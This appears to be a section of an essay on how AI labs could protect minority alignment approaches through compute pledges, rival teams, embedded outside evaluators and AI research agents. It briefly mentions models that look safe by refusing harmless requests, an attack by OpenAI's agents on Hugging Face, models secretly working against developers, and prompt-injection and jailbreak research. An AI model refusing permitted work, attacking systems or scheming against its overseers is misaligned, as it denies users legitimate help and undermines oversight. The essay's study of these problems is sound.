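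Chen and colleagues, who used AI agents as alignment researchers, encountered the tax in one of their larger experiments. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful or dishonest behaviour at once in an open model. The researchers scored each retrained version out of 100 and rejected any that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The best version that passed scored 21.6, while the best rejected version scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal test. In a second run on a larger model, all 12 versions that outscored the best accepted version also failed this test.

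The rule was sensible, because a model can look safe by refusing everything. But it affected the final result more than any difference between the agents' ideas did, and a company's rules about acceptable side effects could do the same. Some side effects are also harder to notice than refusals. In the main experiments, all ten reported methods lowered the model's score for following detailed instructions, but by too little to fail the ability check.

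A lab could reduce the tax by using an expensive method selectively. If an extra check doubles the cost of an answer, but the lab applies it only to the riskiest 2 percent of requests, total costs rise by 2 percent. Selective use might suit a Scientist AI that checks other systems' actions, especially since its weaknesses seem to differ from those of post-training. The idea is plausible, but it works only if the lab can tell which requests are risky.

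### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known attempt to reserve computing power for safety research. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

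Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

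The pledge was hard to enforce because OpenAI never explained how it would be measured. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2023 and still kept its pledge. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team had received 5 percent of that amount each year while OpenAI's total doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have fallen to 2.5 percent in the second year and about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

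The team also depended on Sutskever's influence. Kahn's sources said only he had enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's computing power. He voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after OpenAI rehired Altman. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, though another said it had existed from the beginning.

This episode is weak evidence against reserved budgets, because OpenAI never gave the team the budget it had promised. It is better evidence that a vague pledge doesn't protect anyone. A stronger pledge would specify the number and type of chips for each quarter, increase the amount as the lab grows, and let an outsider check the records. These precautions are sensible, but no lab has yet shown that they work.

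A lab's safety budget can also go entirely to the dominant approach. The superalignment team's main published experiments were on weak-to-strong training, which shares most of its likely weaknesses with ordinary post-training. To protect minority approaches, a lab would have to reserve part of its safety budget for methods that rest on different assumptions.

### Rival teams on the same problem

A lab can also have separate teams try different methods on the same problem and judge all the methods by the same tests. Chen and colleagues did this with both people and agents. They collected 30 ideas on seven alignment failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea, and trained models as the researchers instructed. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

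The contest favoured the agents, because they could improve a method after seeing its score, while the people had one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods for each failure, so it was partly due to luck. Still, the researchers compared ideas from very different sources without having to decide in advance which deserved support.

The choice of tests matters a lot in such a contest. In another experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The researchers scored this team on only one benchmark, where its best method closed 71 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. A method that worked more broadly could easily have lost to it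 on the first benchmark.

Time limits can exclude a method too. Few of the agents' methods used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, because training was limited to half an hour. A lab that wants to test slow methods fairly needs a longer contest for them, just as chess programmers needed something besides annual tournaments.

### Publishing what failed

Google DeepMind's 2025 report that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than simple probes is a good example of a lab publishing a negative result. Other groups could learn from it without repeating the work. But the report was about a research tool, and companies have more reason to stay quiet when a method that protects a product fails, because the details might help attackers or competitors.

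Within a lab, sharing failures is easier. Chen and colleagues required every agent to write a short paper describing its method before training began. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result, and each result went to a forum that the agent's whole team could read. In one trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17 percent without it. The researchers ran each version only once, and repeated runs often differed by more than those 6 points, so the trial is only weak evidence that sharing results helps. A forum that ranks every method by score may encourage everyone to copy the top-scoring one.

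### Giving outsiders access

Until recently, outside groups often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late because a model could do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. The paper cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development than the final tests.

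Labs gave outsiders much more access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

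OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and announced pilots for four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the pilots, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the other two.

| Group | What it examines | Arrangement |
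|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

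In September, Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but critics said the pilots fell well short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

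OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz praised the choice of groups and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But "employee-like access", like "20 percent of compute", can mean almost anything until somebody writes down the terms.

The more serious limit for minority approaches is that these programmes exist to check models the labs have already trained in their usual way, and none gives an outside group the job of training a strong model differently. Goodfire's pilot comes closest to helping because it tries interpretability methods on models in training, although Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. There is some evidence that access helps people find problems, since outside evaluators have already made the public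 more aware of safety risks. It is only plausible that it would also help them develop better methods.

The money for this may exist. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, five times what Coefficient Giving offered for technical safety research in 2025. A small fraction of that, plus checkpoints and computing time, would let several outside groups try alternative methods on strong models.

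### Do AI researchers search more widely?

Labs increasingly use AI agents for research, and agents could in principle explore ideas that no person has time for. Chen and colleagues tested whether human guidance would help them do so. The task was to make Phi-4-mini, a small open model, resist jailbreaks. Each team had five agents, and the researchers set up three kinds of team:

- teams with no human idea
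- teams in which all five agents started from the same human idea
- teams in which each agent started from a different human idea

They ran each kind seven times. To measure diversity, they sorted the agents' proposals into eight families of methods and calculated the entropy of each run of 11 consecutive proposals:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of proposals in family i. If all the proposals belong to one family, H is 0 bits. If they are spread equally over all eight, H is 3 bits. Ten proposals in one family and one in another give about 0.44 bits.

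Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the experiment, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, so roughly 10 of every 11 proposals came from the same family. Neither kind of guidance improved the scores. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the gap was within the margin of error.

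The result is good evidence that varied starting points don't keep a search varied for long, but weaker evidence about what agents could do under other rules. The agents were allowed to abandon their first idea after a fair trial, and could all see which method was winning. On a problem with clear scores, moving to the leading method may have been right. The experiment covered only one alignment failure, and all the agents were copies of the same model.

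The research agents may have converged partly because of their own training. The position paper *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites several studies in which post-training made language models' output less varied. If post-training also makes their research ideas less varied, the dominant alignment method may be narrowing the search for alternatives to it. Nobody has tested this explanation on research agents.

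### AI tools in the natural sciences

There is much more data on how AI tools have affected other sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI. Another model represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers then sampled papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured how wide a region each sample covered, which they call its *knowledge extent*.

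The AI papers covered a region 4.63 percent narrower, and they were narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields. Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22 percent less often when that work used AI. They call these groups "lonely crowds" because the papers cite the same popular result without building on each other. Individual scientists had good reasons to join these crowds, since those who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations.

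AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data. Popularity and funding priorities explained almost none of this clustering. Alignment research could narrow similarly, because agents are most useful on failures that already have benchmarks.

The study does not prove that AI narrowed science. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and extra papers on a narrow set of subjects reduce a field's variety only if they draw researchers away from other subjects. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also left out computer science, and most of their data come from the years before chatbots.

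*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In a sample of over one million papers, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. The two studies' findings are compatible, because each paper can combine ideas in an unusual way even if many papers cover the same few subjects. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-assisted grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health are more likely to win funding but less distinctive than others.

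### Assigning agents to unpopular ideas

The best argument that automation will widen the search is its low price. In Chen and colleagues' study, a team of five agents could work for the full 48 hours for about $960, while paying one person to work on a single idea for eight hours would cost $1,200. At those prices, a lab could afford to investigate many ideas that it would never ask a person to spend a month on. Agents also have no careers to protect, and career worries are one reason people avoid unpopular subjects.

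A lab can also require agents to stay with an idea. In an experiment on sycophancy, researchers restricted three teams to certain training methods, and an automatic check blocked all others. Two teams could only train the model to imitate example answers, and each closed at most 6 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The third could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself and closed 19 percent. An unrestricted team closed 26 percent.

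The restricted teams did worse, as expected when the rules exclude useful techniques, and the researchers ran each version only once. But the comparison suggested which technique produced most of the improvement, which the unrestricted team's score alone could not show. In another experiment, the same researchers rejected proposals that were too familiar, which also pushed agents towards new methods, with mixed results. There is therefore some evidence that labs can make agents explore unpopular ideas, but not yet that this leads to better alignment methods overall.

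The $960 covers only the agents' work. The experiments were affordable because they trained small models for half an hour. An agent could write a detailed plan for a Scientist AI or a system based on iterated amplification for a few hundred dollars, but testing the plan at full scale would still require a large training run. As research labour gets cheaper, minority approaches will depend even more on whether labs are willing to give them chips.
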